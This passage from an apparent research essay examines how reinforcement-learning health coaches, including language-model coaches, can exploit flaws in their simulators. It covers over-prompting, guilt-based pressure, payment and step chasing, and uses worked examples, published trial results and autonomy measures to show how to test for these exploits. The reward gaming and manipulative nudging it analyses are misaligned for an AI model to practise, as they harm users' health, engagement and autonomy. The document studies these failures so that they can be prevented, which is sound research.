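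A coach's behaviour can reveal problems that its return doesn't show. If a coach sends as many prompts to users who tire quickly as to users who never tire, it isn't responding to burden, however well it scores. A coach that always uses the harshest wording available, or pays on every possible day, has probably learned that doing so doesn't lower its return.

### Four variants of the walking example

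In StepCountJITAI, a coach that always tailors its messages correctly never loses a user, so the 50-day walking example needs one new rule. Suppose each message adds 0.08 (an invented value) to the dropout risk, each silent day cuts the risk by 10%, and the user leaves when the risk reaches 1.

With daily messages, the risk is 0.96 after 12 messages, and the user leaves after the thirteenth. With a message every other day, the risk just after each message levels off at 0.8, so the user stays. With a message every third day, it levels off at about 0.42. The table shows the extra steps over 50 days.

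| Variant | Daily | Every other day | Every third day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habituation or burden | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Habituation only | 1,900 | 3,335 | 2,723 |
| Burden only | 2,600 | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Both | 1,690 | 3,335 | 2,723 |

Daily messages are best only for a simulated user who has neither reaction. Adding either reaction makes alternate-day messages better, so a developer who tested only the first variant could unknowingly choose a policy that exploits the simulator.

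Alternate-day messages outperform messages every third day in all four variants, so the developer can drop the every-third-day schedule without first determining how users react. This holds only within the range tested. If each message added 0.15 to the dropout risk, a user without habituation would leave after 11 alternate-day messages and 2,200 extra steps, and messages every third day would do better, producing 3,400.

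In the last row, where the user already habituates, adding burden reduces the total for daily messages by only 210 steps, because the fourteenth message would have added just 60 steps and the twentieth none. But the user has deleted the app, whereas a user who was only bored could start responding again if the coach sent fewer messages. The developer should therefore also record how many users remain on day 50.

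### Worst case or regret?

The developer still has to choose between daily and alternate-day messages, and different criteria give different answers. The developer could compare the policies' worst returns or their regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best policy's in the same variant. In the burden-only variant, for example, daily messages have a regret of 5,000 − 2,600 = 2,400 steps.

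| Criterion | Daily | Every other day | Every third day | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst return | 1,690 | 3,335 | 2,723 | Every other day |
| Highest average return | 4,048 | 4,168 | 3,062 | Every other day |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2,400 | 5,000 | 6,600 | Daily |
| Smallest maximum regret, without the first variant | 2,400 | 0 | 1,600 | Every other day |

Minimising maximum regret favours daily messages because of the first variant, whose simulated user never tires of anything. Alternate-day messages lose 5,000 steps there, more than daily messages lose in any other variant. This seemingly cautious criterion therefore picks the policy that drives users away.

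A small change in how the variants are weighted can also reverse the ranking by average. Alternate-day messages win narrowly when the four variants count equally, but daily messages win once the first variant has more than about 27% of the weight. A developer could accidentally cause this by adding a few more variants in which users hardly react. Counting how many variants each policy wins has the same problem.

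Pulick and colleagues used conditional value-at-risk, a criterion between the average and the worst case. It averages the regret over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. By this measure, their algorithm for planning around burden and fatigue had between a third and a half of the regret of the next-best method. Short-sighted methods were good enough for some types of simulated patient, so a plain average could have understated the value of planning for the others.

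### Which variants should count?

The first variant is useful for finding exploits, since the reversal is only visible by comparison with a user who lacks the reactions. But it shouldn't have much influence on the choice of policy, and a developer can leave it out at that stage. The first HeartSteps trial found that the effect of suggestions faded, which is evidence that a typical user doesn't respond to the fiftieth message exactly as to the first.

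Removing the impossible extreme may not be enough. Suppose the developer replaces the first variant with a mild one in which each message adds 0.01 to habituation instead of the default 0.05. Daily messages then yield 7,450 steps and alternate-day messages about 4,670. The maximum regret for alternate-day messages is about 2,780, still more than the 2,400 for daily messages. Alternate-day messages have the lower maximum regret only if the mildest variant adds more than about 0.012 per message, so the lower end of the range needs as much justification as the upper end.

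It also helps to find the parameter value at which two policies tie. With habituation only, daily and alternate-day messages tie when each message adds about 0.023 to habituation. At that rate, a message loses about 46% of its effect after 20 daily messages. To choose between the two schedules for such users, a trial only needs to show whether the loss is clearly larger or smaller than that.

Researchers sometimes turn off one of the simulated users' reactions so they can study something else. The experiments in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) used the original version of StepCountJITAI with the dropout threshold set above 1. No simulated user could leave, because the dropout risk can never exceed 1. This setting is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but a developer who used it to test a coach would also need at least one variant in which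 users can quit.

### Training on the variants

Testing a finished policy on the variants shows where it fails. A developer can also train the policy on the variants, for example by drawing each simulated user's parameters at random, so that the policy learns to do well on average across them.

Karine and Marlin's StepCountJITAI can give each simulated user different rates of habituation and recovery. In their main experiment, it drew these rates from between 75% and 125% of the default values. Based on the simulator's average effects, messages every other day work better than daily ones throughout that range. A coaching policy would therefore be trained on users who habituate at different rates, but none who habituate slowly enough for daily messages to work better.

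Training on a mix of simulators can teach a coach to adapt to each user. In the four-variant example, the first message adds 190 steps if the user habituates and 200 if not, so the coach could identify habituating users after one message and switch them to alternate days. Real step counts are so noisy that identifying these users would take many messages.

Burden is harder to detect because it has no visible effect until the user leaves. A user who keeps walking 200 extra steps might never tire of the messages or might be about to delete the app. If the two kinds of user are equally common, they average 6,300 steps with daily messages and 5,000 with alternate-day messages. A coach that had to choose one of these schedules to maximise the average would send daily messages and lose every easily burdened user.

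If the coach can choose any pattern of days, it might exploit the simulated limit instead. It could send messages on the first 12 days, which raises the risk to 0.96, then slow down just enough to stay below 1. This fits more than 30 messages into the 50 days, compared with 25 on the alternate-day schedule. But it works only because every burdened user leaves at exactly 1. Drawing the limit at random for each user would make this schedule unreliable.

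A more cautious method is to train for the worst case, by repeatedly improving the policy in whichever variant it currently does worst. This can produce a coach that never sends anything. Suppose a fifth variant contains a user who resents every message and walks 20 fewer steps each time. Over 50 days, the results for this user are:

- daily messages: −1,000 steps
- every other day: −500 steps
- every third day: −340 steps
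- no messages: 0 steps

Sending no messages now has the best worst-case result, even though messages on alternate days add at least 3,335 steps in every other variant. A coach could try one message and stop if the user walked less, but its worst case would still be 20 steps lower than with no messages. Once the range includes a user whom every message harms, training for the worst case doesn't reward a policy for helping other users.

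Regret avoids this problem because it also counts the steps that a silent coach fails to add. If the motivation-free variant is excluded, the maximum regret is 5,000 steps for silence and 500 for alternate-day messages. Another solution is to make resentful users a minority in each simulated population, which is more realistic than a variant in which everyone is resentful. The coach can then score higher by identifying these users and not messaging them.

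Whichever method the developer uses, they should keep some variants out of training. A policy trained on every variant may have learned their peculiarities, such as the exact dropout limit, and a good score on them would then be weak evidence that it can coach other users.

### Reversals in published tests

Some research teams have run policies on simulator variants before a trial. In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) built 15 variants to prepare a coach for MiWaves, a 30-day study of an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. The variants combined three sizes of message effect with five patterns of habituation, ranging from none to strong habituation in every user. The score measured app engagement, with a maximum of 180.

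The table shows the results for the smallest message effect. The pooled algorithm learns one policy from everybody's data, while reBandit also adjusts to each person. Both include a penalty for sending messages.

| Coach | No habituation | Strong habituation in half of users | Strong habituation in all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| reBandit | 128.5 | 123.2 | 119.6 |
| Pooled algorithm | 127.8 | 123.2 | 119.6 |
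| Coin toss | 127.8 | 119.0 | 110.3 |

A developer who tested only users without habituation would see no reason to prefer the pooled algorithm to a coin toss. With strong habituation in all users, the pooled algorithm beat the coin toss by about 9 points, and reBandit's small lead over the pooled algorithm disappeared. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lost lead to how they built the variants. Adding the same kind of reaction to many users made them more alike, which left less to gain from personal adjustments. Real people may differ more when habituation is strong, so a good variant should change how much a reaction varies between users as well as its average.

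A simulator variant can also make ignoring burden look safe. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) describes seven variants of a simulated population based on 42 people from the second HeartSteps trial. In the variant where suggestions did far more good than harm, two methods that ignored effects on later days did about as well as one that planned ahead, because the best policy was to send suggestions almost every time. The planning method did best in the other six variants, and its advantage was particularly large when the researchers strengthened the harm.

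Gao and colleagues adapted this population to study when a coach should ask users about their commitment to being active. Each day, the coach decides whether to send a survey and whether to send a walking suggestion.

The simulations varied how much the effect of a suggestion depends on commitment, and therefore how useful a survey is. They also varied how much a survey reduces engagement with the app. Both are effect sizes, measured relative to the unexplained day-to-day variation in commitment. The table shows which approach earned the most reward, averaged over 42 simulated users and 50 repetitions.

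| How much suggestions depend on commitment | No survey burden | Burden of 0.010 | Burden of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Survey every day | Never survey | Never survey |
| 0.119 | Survey every day | Learn when to survey | Never survey |
| 0.191 | Survey every day | Learn when to survey | Never survey |

This is a published example of the reversal that the test is meant to detect. The HeartSteps data included no surveys of this kind, so a simulator fitted to them has no survey burden, and the best policy is to ask every day. Adding a burden of only 0.039, well below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered a small effect, makes it best never to ask.

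To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small from commitment scores alone, a trial with randomised surveys would need roughly 20,000 person-days of data, about twice what 42 people could provide in 36 weeks. A trial that also tracked app use might need less, but a developer may have to choose a policy without knowing which column applies.

When surveys imposed no burden, the coach that learned when to survey was never far behind the one that surveyed daily. With a burden of 0.039, it at first fell behind the coach that never surveyed but later gained reward faster, so a longer simulation might have changed the ranking. It also surveyed less when surveys did more harm and more when they were more useful.

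However, Gao and colleagues set the size of the burden by hand, and they also forced engagement to have at least a slight positive effect on commitment for every simulated user. The study therefore shows that a small burden could reverse the ranking, but not that real surveys impose one.

The newest of these tests found that the main rankings of coaching policies were stable across simulators. To prepare for the ADAPT trial, Liu and colleagues made two variants of their simulator, one with a stronger burden and one with a stronger benefit. They simulated 200 trials with 75 users in the original and in each variant. In all three versions, policies that gave more weight to later weeks beat those that gave them less, which is a good reason to plan ahead in the real trial.

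But the standard planning algorithm did no better than a coin toss in any version. Its probability of sending a suggestion barely changed over time in either the morning or the afternoon, which helps explain why. The method that beat the coin toss estimated how much each suggestion had contributed to the weekly score, and learned to send more suggestions in the morning. A developer who saw only the standard algorithm's return might have concluded that timing doesn't matter, when the algorithm had not learned much about it.

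### When every variant has the same gap

Simulator variants built by one team may all omit the same user reaction. Trella and colleagues varied how strongly their simulated users habituate to messages, but assumed in every variant that a message could never immediately worsen brushing. Testing a coach on these variants therefore could not reveal whether its messages annoy people into skipping a session.

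The three ADAPT variants share a different kind of assumption, an expert-drawn diagram of what affects what. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on this diagram. Making burden stronger or weaker cannot reveal an effect that the diagram omits.

Adding more variants of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose some real users take off their wristbands after a bad week because they don't want to see the count. A developer could build all 243 variants from the five parameters and never simulate such a user. A policy that wins in all 243 is safe only against errors in those five numbers. Conversational coaches can have the same problem. The ambivalent, emotional and resistant clients used to test DACT are useful variants, but if the same language model plays every client, they may all give in to the same argument.

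Researchers can partly remedy this by breaking their own assumptions on purpose. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* does this in three variants, including one where suggestions change a user's commitment through a route missing from the researchers' diagram. The planning method still did best in all three, probably because it learns the value of its actions from experience instead of relying on the diagram to predict what users will do. This is better evidence than another change in the strength of burden would provide, but the researchers could break only the assumptions they knew they had made.

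## Which of these exploits would harm real users?

A coach can exploit its simulator and still help its users. In StepCountJITAI, daily messages lead to fewer steps than messages every other day, but more than the user would walk without a coach. The harshest message in the reactance example is worse because it can make a user walk less than if the coach had sent nothing.

Users can lose more than steps. They waste effort when they spend time or attention on something that doesn't improve their health, such as reading a reminder to brush just after brushing. They disengage when they ignore or delete a coach that could still have helped them. They can also lose autonomy, and any of these losses can occur without the others. A man who walks every evening because his app makes him feel guilty gets the exercise and keeps the app, but he may wish that guilt influenced him less.

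### What counts as losing autonomy?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act as they want, and autonomy concerns whether those wants are their own. Many accounts of autonomy require both authenticity and competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself. Harry Frankfurt based authenticity on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A woman who takes a walk because she feels like it, and is glad to act on that feeling, meets his condition, but a man who walks because he feels guilty, and wishes guilt didn't motivate him, does not.

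A coach could get around this test by changing what people approve of. If it tells a woman for months that she is lazy, she may come to believe that she deserves the scolding. Asking whether she approves of her own approval doesn't solve the problem, because the scolding could have shaped that too. Some philosophers therefore ask how she came to hold the view, and could discount approval that the scolding produced. Others think that people under someone else's control lack autonomy even if they freely chose that control. Critics reply that, on this view, only people whose way of life the theorist finds acceptable count as autonomous.

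Manipulation is just as hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes accounts that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Its everyday examples include continual nagging, making someone feel guilty and exaggerating the advantages of a choice. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That definition would exclude nagging, which users notice, but would include a coach that has learned to make requests when a user is too tired to argue, because the user can't see the reason for the timing.

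These accounts conflict in the case of a woman who asks her coach to nag her until she goes out. She knows about the nagging and approves of it, so it isn't hidden and it passes Frankfurt's test. It could still count as manipulation under an account based on pressure. For a developer, the most important detail is probably whether she can change her mind. If she can stop the nagging with one tap, it is a service she requested. The nagging is much harder to defend if the coach never asked her and learned from her step count that she gives in at the tenth message.

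A man might join a scheme that pays him to walk because he knows the money will get him to do it. He has chosen his own motive, which Frankfurt's test allows. But he could score lower on the usual motivation questionnaires because his reason to walk is external, just as if someone had pushed him into it.

### How do researchers measure it?

Those questionnaires draw on self-determination theory, which ranks people's reasons for doing something by how fully they have adopted those reasons as their own. *Examining the psychometric properties of the Chinese Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire-3* describes one for exercise, the BREQ-3. People rate 24 statements from 0 (not true for me) to 4 (very true for me), with four statements for each of six kinds of reason. Researchers can combine the average scores for each kind into a relative autonomy index, using weights listed in *Exploring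 person-specific associations of situational motivation and readiness with leisure-time physical activity*.

| Kind of reason | What a typical statement expresses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seeing no point in exercise | −3 |
| External | Other people say I should | −2 |
| Introjected | Guilt about not exercising | −1 |
| Identified | Regular exercise is important to me | +1 |
| Integrated | Exercise fits my life goals | +2 |
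| Intrinsic | Exercise is fun | +3 |

Suppose a keen walker scores 1 for guilt, 3 for importance, 2 for life goals, 3 for fun and 0 for the rest. Her index is −1 + 3 + 4 + 9 = 15. After three months with a pushy coach, her external score has risen to 2 and her guilt score to 3, while her fun score has fallen to 2. Her index is now −4 − 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 6, although she may be walking as much as before.

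The separate scores are more useful than the index that combines them, because different changes can lower the index equally. A two-point drop in the score for fun lowers it by 6, and so does a three-point rise in the score for external reasons. The drop in fun suggests crowding-out, while the rise in external reasons suggests pressure. A newer version, the BREQ-4, also separates guilt about missing exercise from pride in persisting, according to *Impact of two brief behavioral theory–driven professional training programs*. This distinction would help a developer whose coach both praises and scolds users.

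Treatment research uses a similar questionnaire. In *Modelling the Associations Between the Physician–Patient Relationship and Patient Outcomes*, patients rated their reasons for following a doctor's advice, such as pressure from others or a personal belief that it was best for their health. *Predictors of Self-Determined Module Choice* notes that this questionnaire doesn't separate enjoyment from other autonomous reasons. A patient who stopped enjoying walks after being paid to take them, but still believed they were good for their health, could get the same score as before.

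Neither questionnaire is designed to measure whether people have real options. An employee who walks for fun could get a perfect score even if her employer had made the coach compulsory. A developer would have to check separately that users can turn the coach off without losing anything else they need.

### Do people leave because a coach annoys them?

Annoyance is one of many reasons people stop replying. In *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement*, Bhattacharjee, Williams and colleagues (2025) sent 20 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety daily text messages for eight weeks. The messages taught psychological techniques and invited replies. Average daily responsiveness fell from 93% in the first week to 47% in the eighth.

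In interviews, participants said the messages had become predictable and tedious, and one called them a chore. Another felt like a failure after not reading and answering a message. Replies shouldn't be treated as a sign of satisfaction, because someone may answer every message just to avoid this guilt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues traced most of the disengagement in their study to other things in people's lives, including exams, childcare, illness and moving house. People often stopped replying even though they liked the programme. One participant missed several days with COVID-19, found the backlog of messages daunting and gave up. A coach that paused after a few days of silence might have kept that person.

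The study had no group that received fewer messages, so it cannot show how much of the fall the messages caused. If a developer fitted a simulator to these data and treated every silence as annoyance, the simulator would overstate how much messages burden users, and the coach would learn to send too few.

Research on activity trackers gives very different dropout rates, partly because it counts different things as use:

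- Hermsen, Moons and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants for Sustained Use of an Activity Tracker*, followed 711 people in France who had received a free Fitbit. After 100 days, 74% were still using it, but only 16% were after 320 days.
- Clark, Gresham and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Engagement Patterns With Connected Wearable Devices in a Health System*, found that 68% of 8,616 patients in Los Angeles were still sending step counts to their medical records after a year. Phones counted as devices, so some of these patients may have sent data without thinking about it.
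- Karapanos and Gouveia (2026), in *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions*, report that only 38% of people who tried their walking app, Habito, used it for more than a week.

Few of the reasons people report for abandoning trackers concern pushy software. Hermsen and colleagues found that the main reasons were technical, such as flat batteries and broken or lost trackers. In a Canadian survey, *Diffusion of the Digital Health Self-Tracking Movement in Canada*, about a quarter of owners had stopped using their devices. Of these, 43% had lost interest and 20% had a device that malfunctioned. Lost interest could include habituation, but people can also get bored with a tracker that sends no messages.

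People with the most to gain from walking may be the quickest to leave. Clark and colleagues found that people under 35 disengaged earlier, as did those who took fewer than 5,000 steps a day in their first week. In the Canadian survey, people in poor or fair health were more likely to have stopped. A coach that drives away people who were already close to leaving could lose many of the users it was built for.

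Some users who stop using an app later return to it. Lin, Althoff and Leskovec (2018), in *I'll Be Back*, analysed 115 million entries that over a million people made in an activity-tracking app. They report that 76% of users returned after a gap of more than 30 days, and 58% after a gap of more than 90 days. Returning users were about as active as they had been at the start of their previous period of use.

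However, the 76% excludes people whose total use spanned 30 days or less. Lin and colleagues also report that 59% of the included users had at least three periods of use, so the included users averaged at least 2.35 periods, compared with 1.7 for all users. If everyone who was excluded had only one period, at most about 40% of all users returned. People can therefore return after deleting a coach, but a developer shouldn't assume that most will.

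### When is stopping a success?

Some people stop using the tool because they no longer need it. Lin and colleagues found that users were more likely to leave as they approached or reached a goal, such as a target weight. Some returned later, for example after regaining weight.

*Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (Epstein, Caraway and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 193 people who had stopped tracking their activity, money or location. Of the 68 former activity trackers who described life afterwards, only eight (about 12%) had stopped because they had learned enough, but six of those eight still used what they had learned. A former user of budgeting software compared the software to training wheels.

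However, about 46% of the former activity trackers had stopped because tracking was too much trouble, and 16% of the whole group had stopped for that reason and felt guilty about it. A coach that reminds people who feel this guilt of their broken streak could make it worse without getting them to walk.

A simulator can make successful departures look like failures. In StepCountJITAI, the coach earns nothing after a user leaves. One coach might teach a man to fit walks into his commute, so that he deletes the app after 60 days but keeps walking an extra 1,000 steps a day. Another might keep him dependent on its reminders, and he walks an extra 600 steps a day for 180 days. Under this rule, the first coach gets credit for 60,000 steps and the second for 108,000. Counting the man's extra steps through day 180 would raise the first coach's total to 180,000.

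Long use is therefore a poor measure of benefit. *The ABC of digital health* (2026) warns that external hooks can keep people engaged with an app without maintaining the behaviour it is meant to support. It also notes that a streak that can be lost motivates people well as long as they feel able to keep it going. Someone who opens a walking app at 11.55 pm to save a streak adds to its engagement figures but may not have walked any further.

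People who use an app more sometimes report better results. In *How do people plan digitally* (2026), the most engaged users of a planning app reported achieving more of their goals than the least engaged. But only 70 to 74 of 904 users completed the relevant questions, and motivated people may both use the app more and achieve more. In the six-month trial described in *Physical Activity Monitoring Using Wearable Devices in Young Adults*, participants wore their Fitbits much less over time, while their recorded activity stayed about the same. Participants may no longer have needed the device, or the least active people may have stopped wearing it.

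### Who loses when the average improves?

A policy can improve the average while harming some users. In the earlier example, half of users had a reactance weight of 1 and half had a weight of 9. A message at forcefulness level 6 adds 204 steps for the tolerant users and removes 84 for the others. The average rises by 60 steps, so a developer who looked only at the average would prefer this message to sending no message.

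*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) looked for such differences in a language-model coach that seven students had used. The coach could reply directly or use a tool to search the web, analyse the student's health data or send an email. The students rated 280 of its replies.

Offline policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how another would have performed. It gives extra weight to moments when the old policy acted as the new one would. For example, if the coach used a tool in a quarter of similar situations, each reply that used a tool counts four times towards the estimate for a policy that always uses one.

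Always using a tool had the highest average combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But it would have harmed students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, lowering their score for tool results and engagement by 0.315 and their satisfaction by 1.436 on a standardised scale.

The evidence for this harm is thin. Ozolcer and Bae divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. The confidence intervals for the two policies overlap, and which one scores higher depends on how the scores are combined. On the unweighted score for tool results and engagement, never using a tool scored higher, 0.328 to 0.229. The study also looked at tool use rather than nagging, payment or pressure.

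It is still a useful model for checking a coach if the developer has enough users in each group. Zhao warns that a noisy result showing no difference between groups isn't evidence that a policy affects them equally. With seven users, a developer could easily miss a real harm or find one that doesn't exist.

### Could the harm be too small to matter?

There is a good case that getting sedentary people to move is often worth sending them a few irritating messages. A user who is tired of notifications can turn them off in the phone's settings, whatever the developer wants. Payments usually get people walking more, and in trials the average benefit continued after the payments ended. Hermsen and colleagues cite an estimate that physical inactivity causes 6% of deaths worldwide, which is a much greater harm than irritation.

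Frequent prompts may not drive people away. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes a trial in which users of Drink Less received a daily notification, notifications on random days or none. Users in the random group opened the app within an hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 4% of evenings without one. The median time until users stopped opening the app for at least a week was 11 days in both groups with notifications and 7 days in the group without.

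The difference between 11 and 7 days was not statistically significant. The daily and no-notification groups each had fewer than a third of the 400 people the researchers wanted, so the trial could have missed a benefit or a harm. It also tested at most one notification a day, so it is weak evidence about a coach that sends five.

The danger of inactivity is a strong argument for having a coach, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two coaches. If one exploits the simulator, then by definition the other does better with real users on the same reward. Users who turn off notifications also lose the useful prompts along with the useless ones. And people can only refuse what they notice, so a patient whose watch misses her steps may never find out why the coach has stopped suggesting walks.

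### How do the four exploits compare?

Over-prompting is probably the most common problem but one of the least serious for each user. There is good evidence that many prompts are wasted, since their effect fades and many arrive at times when they are no use. Most people can notice the excess prompts and mute them. The main exceptions are people who are ill or overwhelmed, who may take each unanswered message as another failure.

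Step chasing is harder to notice because the step count keeps rising. A user who gives up harder exercise for easy steps can waste months, and a patient in rehabilitation may not have months to spare. Karapanos and Gouveia point out that daily goals can become constant reminders of missed expectations. Such reminders are especially unfair to someone with a walking frame who met the goal but whose watch failed to count the steps.

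Payment looks like the least harmful exploit on average. Users can see the offer and usually decline it, though declining is harder for someone who needs the money. Payment may still make people who already liked walking enjoy it less.

Pressure is the greatest threat to autonomy. Controlling language makes people angry, although its effect on their behaviour appears small. People who give in out of guilt may be at greater risk than those who resist, because their step counts make the coach look successful, while resistance at least shows the developer that something is wrong. A language-model coach can also pressure people in a friendly tone, which makes the pressure harder to recognise than a blunt order.

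The table combines the evidence with these judgements.

| | Over-prompting | Step chasing | Payment | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Good evidence | Good evidence of miscounting, less of people switching to easier exercise | Little evidence, as payments usually increase activity | Weak evidence that it reduces healthy behaviour |
| Lost engagement | Mixed evidence | Weak evidence, mainly from short experiments on enjoyment | Mixed evidence, with a later shortfall in one large trial | Good evidence of resistance in counselling, little about people leaving apps |
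| Lost autonomy | Little evidence, and a minor concern for most users | Little evidence | Good evidence for simple, enjoyable tasks, little for walking | Good evidence that people feel controlled, little about lasting effects |
| Reversible after the coach stops? | Mostly, but many who leave won't return | Mostly, except for lost training or rehabilitation | Usually, but few trials followed people for long | Unknown |
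| Can the user notice and refuse? | Yes, by muting the coach | Often not, because the count looks good | Yes, unless they need the money | Orders are obvious, but guilt and flattery may not be |
| Most exposed | People who are ill, overwhelmed or already doing well | People who walk slowly or with aids, cyclists and swimmers | People who already enjoy the activity or need the money | People who resent being told what to do, and people who comply out of guilt |

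## How can developers guard against reactions they cannot yet model?

A developer can test a coach on every simulator variant they can think of and still leave out a reaction that matters. Some safeguards work without a model of that reaction. The developer can randomise prompts, limit what the coach may do, let users overrule it and measure more than step counts. But these safeguards also mean that users miss some useful prompts, receive some useless ones or have more questions to answer.

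### Randomising every prompt

A micro-randomised trial, such as the first HeartSteps trial, uses a weighted coin toss to decide each time whether the program sends a prompt. Developers can then measure the effect of prompting by comparing moments with and without a prompt, and they need no theory of motivation to do so.

The comparison can also show that an effect is fading. Suppose a six-week trial runs in spring, when better weather leads everyone to walk more. The table gives the average steps in the half-hour after each decision.

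| Week | With a prompt | Without a prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 250 | 110 |
| 3 | 360 | 290 | 70 |
| 6 | 360 | 350 | 10 |

Step counts after a prompt never fall, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the decline in the prompts' effect. Fitting the line effect = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) would give β₀ = 110 and β₁ = −20, so the effect shrinks by 20 steps a week. Replacing weeks with the number of recent prompts would test habituation more directly.

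Comparisons with a baseline period are harder to interpret. *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)* reports a small pilot in which heart rate half an hour after the intervention was significantly above baseline in the second week but not in the first or third. The teenagers may have got used to the app, but a change in the weather or their timetable could explain the same pattern.

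A summary of a US National Institutes of Health workshop, *Understanding heterogeneity of responses to, and optimizing clinical efficacy of, exercise training*, lists other questions that micro-randomised trials could answer, including what drives people to disengage and whether short-term measures predict long-term outcomes. It also warns that researchers must spend time and money making an app pleasant to use.

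Randomising prompts also has a drawback for users, because some prompts arrive at bad moments and others are withheld at good ones. HeartSteps reduced this problem by letting participants choose the times when a prompt might be sent, about two and a half hours apart, and by sending nothing to people who were already walking.

Analysts can still exclude the most informative people when they analyse the data. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalyses the first HeartSteps trial but leaves out ten of the 37 participants because they never interacted with the app. That may suit the paper's purpose, but a developer who wants to know why people ignore a coach would need to study those ten.

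A trial also measures reactions only to the doses it delivers. If a participant has a 30% chance of getting a suggestion at each of five daily decisions, all five arrive on about one day in 400. Even if everyone had always been available, the first HeartSteps trial's 1,554 person-days would have included about four such days, probably no two in a row. The trial can show how one more suggestion affects someone who gets one or two a day, but not how five a day would affect them over a month. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to five a day and accept that some of them may delete the app.

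### Correcting the simulator after each deployment

Gazi and colleagues propose a cycle in which each deployment of a coach corrects the simulator used to design the next one. They call this simulator a JITAI-Twin (a digital twin for just-in-time adaptive interventions). It represents a group of future users rather than one person.

The designers start by drawing a diagram of what affects what, then gather data from earlier deployments and use expert judgement to fill the gaps. They build a simulator and several variants, and use them to choose which coach to deploy. Data from that deployment then go into the next version of the simulator.

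HeartSteps shows how this works and why it is difficult. The first trial took place in Michigan with one brand of wristband, and the second in Seattle with another brand and with people who had raised blood pressure. The second trial's coach also used a measure of app engagement that the first trial had not collected, so the designers had to fill in those values for their simulated users before the second trial supplied real ones.

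But the next version will try to improve how people feel about physical activity, which the earlier trials didn't measure. The designers are now inferring those feelings from how much people walked with and without prompts. A man who walked every evening out of guilt might seem to enjoy it. The new deployment should reveal such errors, but only after people have used a coach the designers chose using the faulty simulator.

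Gazi and colleagues' other two clinical examples are Oralytics and MiWaves. The Oralytics simulator included delays in receiving data from the commercial toothbrush. The MiWaves simulator helped the team choose reBandit, but the team could not observe engagement directly and had to use a stand-in.

The full cycle is still largely a proposal. Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that each example simulator they have shared informed only one deployment, and that the benefit of each recommended step still needs testing. Months or years can also pass between deployments, and users and technology change in that time.

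Deployment data have the same gap as trial data, and it can be wider because a learned policy avoids actions that seem not to work. If a coach stops coaching a patient because her watch misses slow steps, it also stops collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. A simulator updated with its data would keep the error.

In their survey of reinforcement learning, Gazi and colleagues describe two standard precautions for learning a new policy from old data. A developer can pessimistically estimate the value of actions the old policy rarely or never tried, or keep the new policy close to the old one. Both make the new policy less likely to pressure users in untested ways, but also make it harder to discover that an untested message would work better.

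### A bandit that expects people to tire

A coach that never stops randomising can avoid part of this problem. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, describe one that also models how people tire of messages and recover. It tracks a hidden state for each person and each option, including silence:

- next state = A × current state + B × (1 if the coach chose this option) + K
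- expected reward = C × current state + D × θ

θ is the option's underlying effect, which is the same for everyone, and each user has their own state. Suppose that for one message A is 0.9, B is −5, K is 0, C and D are 1, and θ is 60 steps. A user new to the message walks 60 extra steps after receiving it. If the coach sends it at every decision, the state falls towards −50 and the message adds only about 10 steps. After seven decisions without it, the state recovers to about −24 and the message adds 36 steps.

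The coach can't observe the state, so it keeps a range of plausible values for the state and effect of each option. At each decision it draws a random value from each range and chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. It then updates its estimate for that option from the result and uses the equation to move every option's state forward, so a message that has gone unused for a while becomes attractive again.

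However, the coach considers only the reward from the current decision, so it can still send too many messages, as the bandit did in the StepCountJITAI example.

Li and colleagues also set a minimum and maximum probability for every option. Without these limits, the coach might quickly settle on one message and leave researchers with too little data to tell whether the others work. For A between 0 and 1, the minimum is:

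p_min = (1/T) × [(1 + A)/(1 − A) + 2σ²z²/(N × D² × Δ²)]

T is the number of decisions per person, N is the number of people, σ is the noise in the reward, Δ is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, and z depends on how much risk of error they accept.

This example uses values in line with one of the paper's simulations: 15 people with 90 decisions each, Δ = 1, D = 1, σ = 1.25 and z = 3.24. The minimum is about 6% per option if A is 0.5 (people recover quickly) and about 24% if A is 0.9 (they recover slowly). If the options are two kinds of message and silence, a quick-recovering user would get a message at 12% of decisions or more, and a slow-recovering user at 47% or more.

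The rule therefore requires sending the most messages to the people who take longest to recover from them. Recruiting more people barely helps, since the minimum for A = 0.9 would still be 21% with unlimited participants. Doubling the length of the trial would halve the minimum, but the same number of messages would be spread over twice the time. Li and colleagues say that their minimum is higher than strictly necessary and suggest lowering it where messages carry more risk.

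They tested the method on simulated office workers, using data from a real trial. Every half-hour of an eight-hour day, the coach sent a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no prompt. Its reward was the reduction in sitting time. Across 1,000 decisions, or about 12 working weeks, the method beat ordinary Thompson sampling, which does not model habituation. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also beat an older method that does.

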